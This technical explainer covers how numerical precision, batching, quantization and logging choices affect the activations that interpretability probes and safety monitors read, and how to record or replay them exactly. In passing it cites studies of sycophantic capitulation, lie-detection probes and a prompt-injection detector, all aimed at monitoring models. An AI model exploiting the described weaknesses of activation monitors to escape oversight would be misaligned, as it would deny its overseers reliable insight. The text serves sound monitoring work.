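Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found a much larger difference in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to users. They ran the same prompt in bfloat16 on an Apple computer and in float32 on its processor, and compared the activations layer by layer. The lowest cosine similarity was 0.9757, where 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction. For two vectors of equal length, that corresponds to a relative distance of $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.9757)}$, or 22 per cent. This figure describes the worst layer on a single prompt, while Khatri's 1 per cent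 is a median over thousands of texts, so the two do not conflict. But a typical value is evidently a poor guide to the worst layer of another model on another machine. Because of the difference they found, Aamir and Bin Adil ran their whole study in float32.

### How often a verdict changes

A linear probe with weights $w$ and threshold $b$ classifies an activation $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x - b$. If a second run produces $x + \delta$, the classification changes only when $w \cdot \delta$ has the opposite sign to the original score and a larger magnitude. This requires $x$ to be closer to the probe's boundary than the length of $\delta$. Few activations are that close when the noise is about 1 per cent.

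Khatri compared 174 pairs of runs that differed in batch size, precision or both, with 488,070 pairs of verdicts at each position. The probes in this comparison read the final layer. The table separates texts where the two runs' tokens matched at all four recorded positions from texts where at least one differed.

| Position the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Where the tokens matched | Where the texts diverged | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
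|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, 0.076 per cent of verdicts changed. By token 20, a fifth of the texts had diverged, and they accounted for about 96 per cent of the changed verdicts. Where the tokens matched, 0.12 to 0.15 per cent of verdicts changed at each generated position. That rate may be slightly too high, because some of those texts could have differed at positions Khatri did not record. In float32, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons across the four positions.

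The steep rise in the "diverged" column comes partly from how the table sorts the texts. A text that diverged at token 15 counts as diverged in every row, including the row for token 5, where its two versions were still identical. Only 33 per cent of the diverging texts had split by token 5. If the verdicts on the others changed at the matched rate, about 11 per cent of the verdicts changed on the texts that had split by then, not far below the 12.9 per cent at token 20. A probe's verdict therefore changes roughly one time in eight or nine when the text differs, even early in the answer.

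Similar numerical noise changes the tokens a model generates far more often than it changes a probe's verdicts. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered 2.1 per cent of the first tokens the model generated, but only 0.14 per cent of probe verdicts at the prompt. The probe decides between two classes, and most examples lie well away from its boundary. The model picks from a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, and the two most likely tokens often have similar probabilities.

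The probe for violence can therefore be used on the last token of the programmer's question in almost any rerun, but halfway through the refusal it can be used only if the rerun has the same tokens as the original. Khatri's figures for runs with matching tokens compare two decode runs, but a replay computes the generated positions in prefill, so the figures only suggest how well a replay would do.

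Changing the configuration would probably affect accuracy more on harder tasks. The study's probes were right about 74 to 87 per cent of the time on film reviews and 91 to 99 per cent on spam. At generated positions, changing the configuration moved accuracy by an average of 0.36 percentage points on the reviews and 0.20 on the easier spam task. Safety monitors often have to make finer distinctions while raising very few false alarms, which can put more cases near the decision boundary.

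The labels also simplified the analysis because they described the prompt. A positive film review stays positive whatever the model writes after it. If a probe is meant to detect deception in the answer, two different answers may have different correct labels, so the probe's verdicts might differ and both be right. Khatri's 12.9 per cent could be too low for a property of the answer.

### Why stable accuracy hides changed verdicts

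At token 20, 2.76 per cent of verdicts changed while accuracy moved by only 0.31 points. When there are two classes, every changed verdict turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. Let $a$ be the share that goes from right to wrong and $b$ the share that goes from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{changed verdicts} = a + b, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = b - a.$$

In 10,000 examples, the figures for token 20 would mean 276 changed verdicts, with about 150 in one direction and 120 in the other. Accuracy reflects only the difference between those two numbers. The changes in Khatri's data were also split almost evenly, with 6,671 verdicts going from the first class to the second and 6,813 going the other way.

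This near-balance helps a study of thousands of transcripts. The probes still ranked the examples in almost the same order, and the chance that a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one changed by no more than 0.05 percentage points. But the balance doesn't help explain a single refusal, which may be one of the 276. There, the probe's score and its distance from the threshold are more informative than its accuracy on a test set.

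Khatri trained each probe only once, so the study does not show whether retraining a probe with another random seed would change more verdicts than changing the batch size does. The study also has a single author, and no separate group seems to have repeated its findings about probes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty independently support its findings about noise. They measured the same eightfold difference between bfloat16 and float16, and found that batching in float32 changed none of 32,640 next-token choices.

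### Longer outputs

In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, a change of batch size left 25 per cent of texts on different tokens by token 20. Most answers are longer than that. To estimate what happens later, suppose that two matching runs have the same chance $p$ of splitting at every token and never come back together. The share still identical after $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$, so

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1.4\%, \qquad (1-p)^{200} = 0.75^{10} \approx 0.056.$$

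About 94 per cent of the pairs would have diverged by token 200. In float16, where 3.6 per cent diverged by token 20, the same calculation gives 31 per cent.

The constant-rate assumption is roughly right within the 20 tokens that Khatri measured. It predicts that 6 per cent of the diverging pairs would split at the first token and 28 per cent by token 5. Across all the comparisons, the actual figures were 8 and 33 per cent, so splits came slightly earlier than predicted. Even at the lower rate seen after token 5, about 1.3 per cent per token, 93 per cent of pairs would split by token 200.

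The assumption is less safe for a particular text. In the Feynman test, for example, all 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Texts that still agree after 20 tokens probably have fewer near-ties than average, so the rate should fall as the texts with more near-ties diverge, and 94 per cent may be too high. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier work in which batching changed between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of decode steps, depending on the model and the task. At those rates, between 45 and 93 per cent of answers would diverge within 200 tokens. Khan and Kumar R's figure of 69 per cent, for answers of up to 128 tokens with four prompts processed together, also fits this range.

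If 12.9 per cent of verdicts on diverged text still changed at token 200, regenerating the text in bfloat16 would change about 12 per cent of all verdicts there. The true figure could well be higher, because two answers may have much less in common after 200 tokens than after 20.

### Neighbours and rankings

Methods that compare activations with each other are more sensitive to small differences than a probe, which compares each activation with a fixed boundary. For each text, Khatri listed the ten other texts with the closest activations in each run, then divided the number of texts on both lists by the number on either. At the prompt, this overlap averaged 0.95 in bfloat16 and 0.99 in float16. Replacing one of the ten texts lowers the overlap to 9/11, or 0.82, so an average of 0.95 could mean that a little over a quarter of the lists had one text replaced. The noise therefore changed a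 substantial share of the lists, although it changed only about one probe verdict in 700.

At token 20, the overlap in bfloat16 fell to 45 per cent, although only a quarter of the texts had diverged. A text's list of nearest neighbours also changes when its neighbours diverge, even if the text itself does not. Short lists were less stable than long ones, with an overlap at token 20 of 43.5 per cent for the five nearest neighbours and 50.6 per cent for the fifty nearest. Results will probably vary in the same way when someone clusters activations or looks for the past conversation most similar to the refusal.

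Keeping only the top of a ranked list causes a similar problem in work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used one to study how training changes Qwen3-1.7B. They ran 500 prompts through the model, looked for pairs of features, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, that tended to be active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs.

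When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the list on the type of GPU that had produced it, every bit matched. On another type, the lists differed by 0.030 to 0.037, measured as one minus the overlap. A difference of 0.037 means that about 190 of the 10,000 pairs had been replaced. The prompts, weights and software were the same on both GPUs, so text divergence did not contribute. The researchers suspect that rounding reordered the pairs near the cutoff. Training the model again with a different random seed changed the list by about the same amount, 0.034 to 0.038.

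They withdrew one finding because of this. They had trained four copies of the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and counted how many copies had changed by more than the spread between repeated training runs. The count rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training went on, so the effect seemed to grow with training. But they had built the list for the original model on one type of GPU and most of the lists for the trained copies on others. When they rebuilt every list on the same type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3. Their main result held up. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changes the list by 0.057 to 0.062, well beyond the spread between repeated runs.

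Borderline effects can also change in analyses that don't involve ranking. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) repeated one model's bfloat16 experiments in float32. The main findings held, but the significance of one marginal result changed.

### Analyses that sort activations by behaviour

Many studies compare activations from cases where a model did something with activations from cases where it did not. If the model behaves differently in the second run, an activation may move to the other group. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models factual questions, objected to the answers, and labelled each episode by whether the model gave up a correct answer. Labels from float32 runs matched those from bfloat16 runs 88.4 per cent of the time and those from float16 runs 89.6 per cent of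 the time.

They attribute the disagreement to arithmetic alone. That is hard to reconcile with the other measurements, because float16 is about one-eighth as noisy as bfloat16 and should have changed far fewer labels. Another language model assigned the labels and might have graded some nearly identical answers differently. Whatever the causes, about one case in ten changed groups, which is a lot for a study of a weak effect.

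Changing the software can be worse than changing the precision. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition loops more often when it generated text in TransformerLens than when another program ran the same weights. They therefore never compared text from one program with text from the other. Their analysis code was not fully repeatable either. It set thresholds by shuffling labels to measure how well a meaningless direction would score. Python visited the questions in a different order on each run, so the thresholds moved by up to 0.02 even with a fixed seed. In their earlier study, the best score for one of the models had passed its threshold by 0.008.

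### Attribution scores and single features

An attribution score measures how much a word or a neuron contributed to an output. Integrated gradients, a common method, tracks how the output changes as the input moves from a neutral baseline to its actual value. It gives each part of the input a share of that change, and the shares add up to the total.

No published study appears to have measured how attribution scores differ between two runs that vary only in batch size or kernel. The scores are probably least reliable when the top two logits are nearly tied. In the example at position 20, the logit for "I" was only 0.004 higher than the logit for "To". In the small Qwen model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested in bfloat16, changing the batch shifted the gap between the top two logits with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If the refusal had noise of that size, a second run could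 easily reverse the gap, and the attribution scores would then have to sum to a number with the opposite sign. The individual scores might barely change, though. If one word contributes 3 and another −2.996, a change of a few per cent in either can reverse the total, but both words still matter. The ranking of the largest contributions may therefore stay the same even when noise makes the explanation of the final choice unreliable.

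The evidence on single features in a sparse autoencoder has the same gap. Chen and colleagues' list adds up activity over 500 prompts, so it cannot show how often a particular feature would be active in one run and inactive in another. Features that are only just active are presumably the most likely to change in this way.

### Quantized models

Better measurements exist for quantization, but quantization alters the weights, so it is a larger intervention than a change of batch. It matters when the server ran a quantized model and the researcher reruns the full-precision version, or the reverse.

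In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) fed the same tokens to full and quantized versions of Gemma-2-2B and applied the same sparse autoencoder to both. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two versions correlated above 0.9 across 500,000 tokens.

| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
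| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

The 7-bit version had lower perplexity than the original, meaning it predicted the test text better, yet nearly a fifth of its features no longer tracked the originals closely. Checking only the compressed model's performance would have missed this. Most of the features that failed at 6 bits still had correlations between 0.5 and 0.9 with the originals. Weak features were affected most. At 6 bits, 5 per cent of the quarter with the lowest peak activity survived, compared with 92 per cent of the quarter with the highest. Duan used simple rounding, and the better quantization methods that servers often use may do less damage. A control that repeated the 16-bit run unchanged on a smaller model showed no loss, but it did not vary the batch or the GPU.

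Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, reached the milder conclusion that quantization causes no drastic change that would discourage its use. They used integrated gradients to count the neurons that mattered most to five models' answers on a set of yes-or-no questions. For Llama-2-7B, the count was 1,280 at 16 bits, 1,279 at 8 bits and 1,393 at 4 bits. Mistral-7B's count changed more, from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits. Comparing counts has the same weakness as comparing probes by accuracy, because Llama's nearly equal counts at 16 and 8 bits could refer to the same neurons or to entirely different ones. Singh and Sajjad do not report how many neurons were shared.

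Measures that average over many prompts change less. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) scores how strongly a model's activations separate contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, quantization to 8 or 4 bits changed the scores by at most 4.4 per cent. An average difference between harmful and harmless requests might well carry over from an unquantized model to its 4-bit version, but a claim about one weak feature in one refusal probably would not.

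### When the numbers overflow

Float16 was unusable for rerunning Gemma-3-4B, although it is less noisy than bfloat16 and takes up no more memory. Some of Gemma's activations are larger than 65,504, the largest number float16 can hold, so they become infinity. Later steps subtract infinity from infinity or divide one by the other, which gives "not a number" (NaN), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

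In Khatri's float16 runs of Gemma, all the logits and every activation from the middle layer onwards were NaN, at every position and batch size and on all the texts. Developers had reported the same problem and traced it to the way Gemma scales its token vectors, combined with some unusually large weights.

Rounding noise leaves a slightly inaccurate measurement that a researcher could average or correct, but overflow leaves no measurement. The damage is easy to miss in the activations after Gemma's third layer, which were still ordinary numbers. Those at generated positions were meaningless because the model had no valid logits from which to choose the tokens it was reading. A researcher who saved only that layer could train a probe on these activations without getting an error. Checking the logits for NaN and infinity would reveal the problem.

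## Recording activations while the model generates

Saving activations during the original run avoids all the differences measured so far, but it slows the engine down. The slowdown depends on the tool and how much data it saves.

### From the GPU to a file

A recording tool uses a hook, a small piece of code attached to one point in the model, such as the end of layer 16. Whenever the computation reaches that point, the hook can copy the vectors there.

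Those vectors usually belong to several requests. Suppose one forward pass handles the programmer's 20-token question together with one new token for each of three other users. The hook receives 23 rows, one vector per row, without labels showing which request each row belongs to. vLLM keeps a list of the row where each request starts, here 0, 1, 21 and 22, and a matching list of request names. *vLLM-Lens* uses both lists to pick out rows 1 to 20 for the programmer. It repeats this lookup on every pass because the assignment of rows to requests keeps changing.

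The vectors then have to leave the GPU because the engine needs its memory for other requests. vLLM-Lens moves them to main memory and compresses them without loss. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced DMI-Lib, which first copies the vectors into a ring buffer, a reserved area of GPU memory that it reuses in rotation. A separate thread empties the buffer into main memory while the model keeps computing.

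Finally, the tool has to trim the recording, because vLLM's scheduler often computes positions past the end of the answer. vLLM-Lens discards these extra positions. Even a correctly trimmed recording can have one vector fewer than the text has tokens. If the refusal has nine tokens, they fill positions 21 to 29. The model chooses the last token from the vector at position 28 and then stops, so it doesn't need to process position 29. The recording therefore has 28 vectors, whereas a replay of the whole exchange would produce 29.

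### Five tools and their costs

Engines save time by recording the GPU operations of a decode step once, as a CUDA graph, and then launching them all with a single command. Ordinary PyTorch hooks are Python functions, which do not run inside a CUDA graph, so they work only in eager mode, where Python launches each operation separately.

Yu and colleagues measured how much recording activations slows a small Qwen model. Python-style hooks added 22 per cent to the time of a prefill step and 64 per cent to that of a decode step. Hooks built into the CUDA graph, with a ring buffer, added 1.4 and 5.1 per cent respectively. Nearly all the extra time with Python-style hooks came from slower computation, and very little from moving the data.

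vLLM's own extraction feature avoids Python hooks in another way. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that speculative decoding often passes the main model's activations to the small draft model that guesses the next tokens, so vLLM already had a route for moving them. The feature sets up a dummy draft model that does no computation and simply stores the vectors it receives. vLLM then writes them to a file along with the token numbers.

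The first release saved only the prompt's activations. The documentation for vLLM version 0.23.0 still lists no option for saving activations from generated tokens, but a later development version of vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* page, from June 2026, lists one. The option is off by default, so an operator who doesn't turn it on would get activations for the programmer's question but not for the refusal.

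NNsight is a more flexible library that can read the input or output of any module in a PyTorch model at any generation step. *vLLM Hook v1*, from IBM, captures attention queries and keys as well as activations after chosen layers.

The table compares the five tools. Large models need several GPUs. These can split each layer between them (tensor parallelism), hold different layers (pipeline parallelism), hold different experts (expert parallelism) or each run a full copy of the model (data parallelism).

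| Tool | What it reads | Generated tokens | Use of several GPUs | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Yes | All four kinds, across several machines | About 20% slower than plain vLLM, according to its developers |
| DMI-Lib | Almost any vector | Yes | Tensor parallelism, tested on up to four GPUs | 0.4–6.8% offline and about 6% online, according to its developers |
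| vLLM Hook v1 | Activations after each layer, queries and keys | Yes, though most published uses read the prompt | Tensor parallelism | "Small", according to its developers, who give no figure |
| NNsight | Input or output of any module | Yes | Tensor parallelism, when it runs on vLLM | 21–71% in Transformers, according to DMI-Lib's developers |
| vLLM's own extraction | Activations after each layer | Optional in newer versions | Tensor and data parallelism on one machine | 20–42% of prefill throughput, according to DMI-Lib's developers |

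These figures come from different models and workloads, and some are out of date. Most come from people comparing their own tool with others. The vLLM-Lens developers found their tool 10.6 times faster than NNsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM, but they expected a rewrite of NNsight to close most of the gap. NNsight had reached version 0.8.4 by June 2026.

Two published measurements of the first version of vLLM Hook differ widely, probably mostly because they involved different amounts of data. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, used it to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Detection raised the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, about 1 per cent. Yu and colleagues found that the same version took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce a first token, even at one request per second. The detector needs only the queries and keys of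 a few dozen attention heads, while Yu and colleagues saved the activations of every layer, and the model could not continue until each copy finished. Neither measurement describes the later version 1 well, because it builds its hooks into CUDA graphs by default.

The comparison between DMI-Lib and vLLM's extraction feature also needs some caution. In ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, DMI-Lib's developers ran both on Qwen3-4B with one A100 GPU and did not count the overhead of storage. At a batch size of 32, vLLM's feature reduced prefill throughput by 41.7 per cent and DMI-Lib reduced it by 2.7 per cent, although DMI-Lib captured 13 times as much data. At the reported 24,000 tokens per second, DMI-Lib's capture comes to about 59 gigabytes per second. That is nearly twice what an A100's connection to main memory can carry, so a busy server could not sustain it. The test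 was probably short enough for the buffer to absorb the excess, or it left out part of the transfer.

The choice may also depend on the model. DMI-Lib's project page, *DMI*, describes it as a research preview for the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families. The vLLM-Lens developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four machines.

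### How much to store

The earlier figure of about 260 kilobytes per token assumed 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and two bytes per number:

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes} = 256 \text{ KiB}.$$

For 10,000 tokens this comes to about 2.6 gigabytes. A larger model produces a similar amount of data from much less text. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* reports 1.97 gigabytes for 1,500 tokens from a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, or 5.9 gigabytes if the recording also includes the separate outputs of attention and the MLP. At 256 KiB per token, a service would produce 131 terabytes of activations a day from a million exchanges of 500 tokens each.

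Few analyses need all of that. The next table assumes that the 10,000 tokens come from 20 exchanges of 500 tokens each.

| Saved data | Size | What it rules out later |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers, every token | 2.6 GB | Studying vectors inside a layer, such as queries or MLP neurons |
| Four layers, every token | 330 MB | Following a change from one layer to the next |
| One layer, every token | 82 MB | Using a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on another layer |
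| All 32 layers, last prompt token only | 5.2 MB | Examining anything inside the answer |
| One probe score per token, at four bytes each | 40 KB | Training a new probe, or finding out why a score was high |

The probe for violence needs only the vector from one layer at one position, which takes 8 KiB per exchange. Saving just the probe's score would take four bytes, but the researcher could then test only for violence. If that score was low, a saved vector would still let the researcher use a new probe to test whether the model had taken the question for, say, an attempt to break into someone's computer. vLLM Hook can also average the vectors over positions, which saves space but can hide a strong signal at a single word.

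Recording activations at fewer token positions can save time as well as space. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook* page, capturing only the last token adds a delay that does not grow with prompt length.

### When recording changes the run

A hook can change the activations it records. When a compiler merges several operations into one kernel, intermediate results can stay in float32. A hook placed between those operations forces the program to write the intermediate result to memory in bfloat16, which adds a rounding step. Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM. In bfloat16, hooks on the queries and keys changed the model's output, while hooks on the attention values and the MLP left it bitwise identical. In float32, none of these hooks changed the output.

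This complicates research on attention. As ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* explains, fast attention kernels never write out the attention weights, so an ordinary hook cannot save them. vLLM Hook instead saves the queries and keys and recomputes the weights for chosen heads, but the queries and keys are the two places where DMI-Lib's hooks altered the output.

Other parts of the serving configuration may have to change too. Switching to eager mode can undo the merging of operations throughout the model. vLLM's extraction uses the setting that normally names a draft model, so it apparently cannot run alongside real speculative decoding. It also requires turning off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts across several passes. Recordings also take up GPU memory that the KV cache could use, which can make batches smaller.

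None of this matters if recording is always on, because the activations then come from the same run that produced the user's answer. If a team switches recording on only after something strange has happened, the instrumented server is configured differently from the one that produced the original answer. Sending it the programmer's question again is then a regeneration, with the same uncertainty as any other.

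### Missing positions

Prefix caching leaves gaps in a recording because a hook can copy only what the engine computes. If the cache holds the first 16 tokens of the programmer's 20-token question, the forward pass processes only the last four. The vector for position 20 is then in the fourth row of the recording. Code that looks for it in the twentieth row will fail or, once the refusal is long enough, return a vector from the refusal instead.

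Earlier patches to vLLM avoided such problems by turning prefix caching off, which slows the server and can change its output, as the agent experiments with caching showed. Schmitt-Ulms describes a better solution, in which vLLM's extraction keeps activations in the same kind of memory blocks as the keys and values. When a new request reuses a prefix, the activations saved with it are still available. These activations from an earlier request are the right ones to study because the same computation produced the keys and values that the model uses to generate the new answer.

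Heavy traffic can also cause gaps in the recording. Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 of DMI-Lib's hooks in a test that only processed prompts. The hooks produced data faster than the GPU could send it to main memory, and the overhead rose to between 575 and 726 per cent. By default, DMI-Lib slows the model down until the recording catches up. Operators can instead choose to drop some requests from the recording, which reduced the overhead in one test from 692 to 56 per cent. One built-in rule drops the newest requests first, so the recorded sample may underrepresent busy periods. This could distort a comparison between refusals and helpful answers, for example, if they tend to occur at different times of day.

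In NNsight, if a researcher loops over all generation steps without setting a limit, code after the loop in the same block never runs. A command placed there to save the final logits would save nothing, and NNsight would issue a warning but not an error.

### Vectors from the wrong side of a normalization

A recording can be complete and still contain the wrong vectors. Most current models rescale the last layer's vector before turning it into logits, usually with RMSNorm:

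$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{g_i\, x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and the $g_i$ are learned weights, one for each entry. With $x = (3, 4)$ and $g = (1, 2)$, the result is about $(0.85, 2.26)$. The ratio of the second entry to the first has risen from 1.3 to 2.7, so the vector's direction has changed as well as its length.

vLLM saves the last layer's vectors before this step, while Transformers returns them after it for Llama and many similar models. A probe trained on one version will accept the other without an error, because both vectors have 4,096 entries, but its scores will be unreliable. To find out which version a file contains, a researcher can apply the normalization and the output matrix to a saved vector and see whether the result matches the logits from the same run. If it matches only when the normalization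 is left out, the file already contains normalized vectors.

Engine updates can also change where a tool attaches. *v0.29.0*, a vLLM release from September 2026, changed which component runs the model by default. vLLM Hook v1 requires the new component, whereas the tool's first version overrode parts of the old worker code. A recording should therefore include the engine version, the tool version and the exact point where the hook was attached.

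### When live capture is worth its cost

None of these tools can recover activations they weren't set up to record. vLLM Hook, for instance, needs a configuration file that names the layers and positions in advance. Activations for the refusal would exist only if the operator had already been recording every request.

Recording activations for every request can take more computing time than replaying only the interesting cases. If recording adds 5 per cent to the computing time of each request, recording 1,000 requests adds as much as answering 50 more. Replaying an answer takes less computing time than generating it did, because the model processes all the tokens in parallel. Someone who examines fewer than about one transcript in 20 would therefore use less computing time by replaying them, and would also need less storage.

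Live capture is worthwhile when a monitor has to act before the answer is finished, since a replay would come too late. It is also the safest choice when small numerical differences could change the result, as when explaining why the model produced "I" rather than "To" at position 20, or when the original run depended on something nobody can reconstruct, such as other users' requests competing for the same experts. For probes that read clear-cut properties, numerical noise changes so few classifications that saving the exact tokens for a replay is usually enough.

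An operator who does not know which activations will matter could still save those from one layer at the last token of every prompt. This takes about 8 gigabytes for a million exchanges, and it would have been enough to test the suspicion about the word "kill".

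## Replaying a saved transcript

If nobody recorded the activations behind the refusal, the researcher can replay the exchange. Running the forward pass takes a few lines of code, but rebuilding the exact input is harder because most logs keep what people want to read and omit much of what the model processed. Mistakes in the input affect the results more than rounding does, since most of the changed probe verdicts in Khatri's tests came from texts that had diverged.

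### What to log

NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* describes the steps between a request and its answer. The server first applies a chat template, which joins the messages into one string and marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It splits the string into tokens, and the model generates new ones. The server then converts the new tokens to text and parses the text into a reply, separating out any reasoning and tool calls. An ordinary log keeps the request and the parsed reply but omits the token IDs, which the activations depend on.

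| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Token numbers of the whole formatted prompt | They include the system prompt, the template's markers and the start token, which the visible text often lacks |
| Token numbers of the whole output | They include hidden reasoning and the end marker |
| Tool results, as tokens | Later output depends on them, and running the tool again may give a different result |
| Versions of the weights and of any adapter, and the quantization | A model's name can stay the same when its weights change |
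| Serving configuration, including any attention mask | Matching it reduces noise, and a different mask changes what the model can attend to |
| Temperature, seed, top-k and top-p | They show how the engine chose each token, although the activations do not depend on them |
| Log-probability of each output token | It is often the only number from the original run that a replay can be compared with |
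| Any intervention on the activations | A replay without it runs a different computation |
| Expert choices, in a mixture-of-experts model | Rounding can change them |

Token IDs and log-probabilities take about four bytes each. A million exchanges of 500 tokens would therefore need at most 4 gigabytes, compared with 131 terabytes for activations at every layer.

Servers that copy the format of OpenAI's interface used to return only text. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, vLLM has been able to return the token numbers of both the formatted prompt and the output since version 0.10.2, if the client sets `return_token_ids`. OpenAI's own public interface returns log-probabilities but no token numbers, as Microsoft points out in its documentation for Agent Lightning, a library for training agents.

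The log should also record whether its log-probabilities were calculated before or after applying the temperature and the top-p filter. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. At a temperature of 0.7, the engine samples the first with probability 0.64. That token's log-probability is −0.51 before the temperature is applied and −0.44 after, so comparing the two would show a gap of 0.07 even if the replay were perfect. Yao, Liu and colleagues had this problem when they compared vLLM with a training engine. vLLM did not return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, so they patched it to return them.

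### Text that turns into different tokens

A tokenizer always splits a given string in the same way, but a model picks one token at a time and can write the same string with another split. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives a simplified example in which a model writes "Hello" as two tokens, and the tokenizer later turns the saved text into one. If the word starts an answer at position 21 and an exclamation mark follows, the sequences look like this:

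| Position | What the model wrote | What the saved text becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | "Hel" (number 3) | "Hello" (number 4) |
| 22 | "lo" (number 7) | "!" |
| 23 | "!" | the next token |

Every later position shifts by one. The activations are also computed from a context that the model never had, so realigning the positions would not correct them.

The error is harder to notice when the number of tokens stays the same. vLLM's developers describe a model that wrote "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer split the saved text into "HAV" and "ING". They say this happens constantly but give no rate. NVIDIA describes both kinds of error for the word "Skinny", which a model wrote as "Ski" and "nny". The tokenizer may merge the pieces into one token or split the word into "Skin" and "ny".

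Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces the remedy to one rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". If an old log has no token IDs, its log-probabilities may still help, because vLLM can list each token's text beside its log-probability. That list usually shows how the text was originally split into tokens.

Tool calls change more often than ordinary text because the server parses them and later writes them out again. In LMSYS's example, the model writes a call as compact JSON, with no spaces after colons and commas. The template adds those spaces when it puts the call into the next prompt, which changes the tokens. vLLM's developers warn that a parser may also correct faulty JSON. A researcher studying why an agent made a malformed call might then replay a version in which the call was valid.

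### Reasoning that drops out of the transcript

Suppose the assistant in the example is a reasoning model that thinks at length about whether "kill" implies violence and then refuses. The programmer replies, "I meant a computer process", and gets a helpful answer. The log contains all four messages and the reasoning. A week later, the researcher passes them through the model's chat template.

According to LMSYS, the default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove any reasoning that comes before the last user message. The rebuilt transcript therefore goes straight from the question to the refusal. The activations at the refusal are then computed as if there had been no reasoning, so a probe for the reasoning behind the refusal would read the wrong context.

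Keeping all the reasoning would not solve the problem either, because the template had already removed the first round of reasoning from the prompt when the model wrote its second answer. The model wrote the refusal with that reasoning in context and the second answer without it, so no single transcript is correct for both.

Agents lose earlier context more often than chatbots. Some agent programs send terminal output to the model as a user message, and each such message can erase the reasoning before it. According to Hugging Face, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also replace dozens of earlier turns with a short summary when the context fills up. The model then works from that summary, which may not appear in the transcript the user sees.

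The safest log stores the prompt and output tokens of every model call separately. Under LMSYS's test, calls can be combined only if each call's prompt and output together exactly match the beginning of the next call's prompt. If all the calls meet this condition, one forward pass over the last call's prompt and output recovers the activations for the whole task, because later tokens cannot affect earlier positions. This saves a lot of computation on a programming task with 30 to 50 turns. If the history changed somewhere, the calls before and after the change need separate passes.

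Hugging Face checked the templates of 19 model families for a narrower version of this property, in which adding a tool result leaves all earlier tokens unchanged. All had it except Qwen3's, which inserts an empty thinking block before a tool call and removes it once the result arrives. Rebuilding a prompt with another program is still risky. Microsoft warns that different frameworks can turn identical requests into substantially different tokens.

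### Running the pass and lining up the vectors

With the tokens in hand, the procedure is as follows.

1. Load the same weights, adapter and quantization in the same number format, on the same type of GPU if possible.
2. Join the prompt tokens and the output tokens into one sequence without adding anything. Some tokenizers insert a start token automatically, which can leave the sequence with two.
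3. Run one forward pass with the original attention mask and with hooks on the chosen layers.
4. Convert the logits to float32 and compute the log-probability of each logged token, applying the temperature only if the logged values include it.
5. Match each vector to the token it produced or the token it had just read, depending on the question.

Off-by-one errors usually happen in the last step. If the prompt has $P$ tokens and the output is $y_1, \dots, y_n$, then $y_i$ sits at position $P + i$, but the model chose it from the vector at

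$$P + i - 1.$$

In the example, this gives position 20 for "I" and position 28 for the last of the refusal's nine tokens. The expression stays the same in Python, which counts tokens and positions from 0, but mixing the two ways of counting produces the error. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) kept a record of expert choices with one fewer row than tokens, because the final token isn't used to predict another.

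The mistake matters most when a study tries to predict what the model will do. A probe at position 20 can test whether the model was about to refuse. At position 21 the model has already read "I", so a probe there could predict a refusal from the word itself and seem to work very well.

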